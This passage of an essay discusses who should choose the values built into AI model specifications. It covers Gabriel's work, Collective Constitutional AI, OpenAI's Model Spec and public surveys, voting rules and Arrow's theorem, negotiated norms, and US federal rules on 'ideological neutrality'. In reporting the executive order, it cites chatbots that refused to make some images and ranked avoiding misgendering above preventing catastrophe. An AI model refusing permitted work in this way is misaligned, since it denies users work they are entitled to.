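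A developer can reduce these risks by personalising some parts of an answer and keeping others constant. In an answer about assisted dying, for example, the user could choose the length, the tone and whether to start from a particular moral tradition. The account of the law and the strongest objections to the user's view would stay the same for everyone. The developer can test this by asking the same question with opposing user profiles and checking whether any fact or major objection appears for one user but not the other.

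## Who may choose the specification

If some parts of an answer stay the same for everyone, someone has to choose them. People who dislike the choice often complain that the developer is imposing its values. The complaint can contain three claims:

- The specification favours some values over others.
- It burdens people who reject those values.
- Those people had no fair say in the choice.

A developer imposes values only when all three conditions are met. Almost every specification favours some values, because a reward has to rank some responses above others, so this alone doesn't show that the developer has wronged anyone.

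Three imaginary chatbots illustrate the difference. A Catholic charity runs the first, which argues against assisted dying. It plainly favours Catholic values, but people who reject them can easily use something else. A national health service runs the second, which won't help patients apply for assisted dying. A citizens' assembly set this rule after hearing from patients, doctors and disabled people. The rule burdens a dying patient who wants to apply, but that patient had the same chance as anyone else to be heard. The third chatbot follows the same rule, but it is the only case of imposition, because a company wrote the rule in private and patients have no other way to apply.

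A burden can be as light as an irritating answer or as heavy as missing information about a treatment. Being able to switch chatbots lightens the burden, but less so if the alternatives have similar defaults because they share a base model or an AI judge.

People can have a fair say in a specification without getting the outcome they want. At a minimum, they must be able to find out what the rule is and object to someone who can change it, under a procedure that doesn't favour one side in advance. Even a fair procedure can produce an unjust rule, such as one, adopted by vote, that withholds medical information from a religious minority, so avoiding imposition is not enough to make a specification just.

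### Fair principles without moral agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives two reasons why a developer can't avoid the problem of conflicting values by finding the correct moral theory and training the model to follow it. First, each of the main Western theories either seems badly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Gabriel takes the second point from John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. Training a powerful AI system on one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and could lead to domination.

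Gabriel asks which principles people could accept as fair while they go on disagreeing. One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, give little guidance on most questions. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. People can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on principles such as justice, but substantial differences over what they meant.

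Another possibility is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a dying patient, a disabled person under pressure or a doctor with religious objections would probably want a chatbot to state the law accurately and not urge anyone to die. It is less clear whether they would want it to help with an application.

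Gabriel also considers voting and public discussion, which can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them. Someone who is certain that assisted dying is murder may see no reason to submit the question to a fair procedure, but might want that protection if their opponents controlled the chatbot. Gabriel adds that the procedure must account for widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

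### Developers decide and publish their rules

At present, developers make most specification choices themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared guide for the company and a reference that outsiders can use to understand, criticise and improve OpenAI's approach. A defender of this arrangement can also argue that a company is responsible for its product and can correct a bad rule quickly.

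The main objection is that readers can criticise a rule but not change it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It responds that it revises the document in response to feedback and is investing in ways to collect public input. That gives outsiders some influence, but the company still judges which feedback deserves a response.

### The public decides

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further and trained a model on principles that members of the public had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collaborated on the project and recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

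Participants used a version of Polis, a website for large group discussions, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements and removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. This reduced 1,127 submissions to 275 statements, which received 38,252 votes.

Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

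GAC(s) = product over groups g of P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. Suppose one group has 65% of the participants, and 95% of that group and 50% of the other agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants then agree, but the score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5). The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the statements they kept was 0.723.

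They rewrote these statements as instructions to an AI judge and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people more. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well at maths and language. Human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

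The public model's answers to opinion surveys were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result isn't a failure of the method, because people with firm views can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score answers part of this objection, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that the software has identified. But with only two groups, the score gives little protection to small minorities. If 5% of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

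The score also favours statements that cause little conflict. "The AI should defend the right to die" would probably fail. "The AI should be impartial" would probably pass, but the judge would then have to decide what impartiality means for assisted dying. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model and had no direct measure of how well it followed the principles.

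OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its existing Model Spec, reported that they largely agreed with it, and changed some rules where they didn't. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts agreement at 80% and says that participants came originally from more than 50 countries. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals. It adopted some of them, deferred some and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also released the data.

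Without a breakdown, an agreement rate of 80% could mean that every rule had a few critics or that one group strongly rejected several rules. Participants only advised OpenAI, which kept the authority to decide.

### Social choice theory supplies the pooling rule

Any public process needs a rule for combining conflicting answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose that rule openly, using what voting theorists know. They expect this to produce fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance. In one proposal, several people rank the same responses, a stated voting rule combines their rankings, and the developer fits the reward model to the combined ranking.

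Their example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose 23 people rank three responses as follows.

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which removes the response with the fewest first-place votes, eliminates C and then picks A over B by 12 votes to 11. In pairwise votes, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The ranked pairs method resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, and picks B.

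No ranking rule avoids all such difficulties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two. He proved that with three or more options, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule must let preferences about other options affect the order of A and B. Refusals can therefore influence that order under other rules as well as the Borda count, though some rules limit this influence better than others.

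Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. Suppose three people would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first person says 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that person wants. The median stays at 6, so the first person gains nothing by lying. But the median also gives the lone critic no influence, however good their reason.

Social choice theory can't determine who should vote or which conditions matter most. Choosing a voting rule by vote would require another voting rule, a regress Gabriel warns of. A supporter can reply that developers who ignore the theory still use a pooling rule, usually one they haven't examined. Conitzer and colleagues accept that legal and political questions remain. Their approach makes the pooling rule explicit, but people still need some other reason to accept it.

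### People negotiate norms for each role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that pooled preferences should not be the target. They regard preferences as evidence of people's values, but evidence that can mislead. In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Pooling the answers measures enjoyment but ignores what the copyright holders are owed. Giving them a veto might be fairer. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's labels will learn to overlook them too.

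One proposal is that people negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. A personal assistant, for example, should respect its user's choices without harming others, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. In stricter versions, a standard must be justifiable to everyone it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. People only have to agree on how a particular kind of system should behave, so they don't need a common scale for comparing all their values.

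Patients, doctors, disability groups and churches might disagree about whether assisted dying is right and still agree that a hospital's information service should explain the law and never recommend death. They could also accept that a campaign group's chatbot may argue for one side, as long as it identifies the group.

Negotiations can fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that systems can then sometimes follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on, and that groups can run separate systems where these cause little harm to others. Where the harm would be serious, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Hypothetical agreement is the weakest part of this argument, because someone has to decide what people would have agreed to. Real negotiations also favour people who lose little by walking away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair agreement needs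 new political and economic institutions as well as better algorithms.

### When the state sets the standard

Governments can also specify how models behave. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, July 2025), sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

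The White House argues that DEI puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. It also cites a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Naming DEI may fit the order's demand for neutrality only in part. The order's definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds. People of many political views would oppose both, though they disagree about what counts as discrimination. But the definition also includes "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of research and political dispute. A model that mentions systemic racism as one proposed explanation for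 a wage gap hasn't necessarily distorted any facts.

The order falls short of its own standard by naming only one ideology. A defender can point out that "such as" introduces an example, so the ban also covers dogmas on the right, and that it applies to manipulating responses, not to discussing an idea. Still, a cautious vendor has a reason to leave out the named side's arguments. A general rule requiring accuracy and equal treatment would cover the altered historical figures and the refused images without naming an ideology. If a later president kept the text but changed the example to Christian nationalism, many supporters of the current order would rightly say that the government had taken a side.

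The guidance for agencies is more even-handed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued in December as memorandum M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding the model's weights.

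Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, a Department of Energy (2026) letter to contracting officers added a standard contract clause. By default, a model must not systematically "favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, including with paired prompts, and correct problems at their own expense. They must also check compliance at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. If they fail to meet these requirements, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. A vendor that trained its model to disfavour DEI by default would appear to break this clause.

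The rules cover only federal purchases, so developers can sell other models elsewhere. They could still affect the public if a developer finds it cheaper to train one model for everyone. An elected president has some authority to set purchasing rules, but people vote for a president on many issues at once, so a general election gives them little say over a particular definition of neutrality. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't by itself give a government the right to decide how AI is used there, since the government may support oppressive practices.

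The memorandum requires vendors to give the information to the agency buying the model, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. A member of the public who suspects bias may therefore be unable to see the evidence the agency relied on.

### What outsiders need to see

Current research practice gives outsiders little to go on. Smart and colleagues found that only 29 of the 94 alignment papers they audited gave the number of raters. To let people detect imposition, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

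- The exact questions and instructions given to raters, and the principles, examples and prompts given to AI judges.
- How many raters took part, how the developer recruited them, and which relevant groups were missing or too small to analyse.
- The split of votes on contested comparisons, by group where this doesn't expose individuals, and how the developer treated ties and discarded labels.
- The pooling rule, any weights, and how the developer chose the responses that raters compared.
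- The base model and AI judges, with their versions.
- Test results for the finished model on contested questions, including approval by people on each side and the worst results as well as the averages.

Even this wouldn't reveal everything the reward model had learned. A developer could also let outside researchers submit their own pairs of opposing arguments and see the scores, without releasing the model's weights.

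The general rules should be public, but some secrecy is reasonable. Raters need privacy, and publishing every safety test could help people evade safeguards. Independent auditors could examine that material in confidence and publish their conclusions.

People who contest a rule also need a way to get it changed. The developer should record who approved each rule and why, announce important changes in advance, and publish its reasons for rejecting objections. Someone outside the company should be able to order a review of rules that impose heavy burdens.

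Suppose a disability group finds that a chatbot rarely mentions pressure on disabled patients when it discusses assisted dying. The published instructions required raters to prefer answers that "respect the patient's choice". The voting records show that only six raters were disabled and that most of those six disagreed with the majority. The group can challenge the instruction and ask for a larger sample of disabled raters. If the developer refuses, an outside reviewer can examine its reasons and require it to reconsider.
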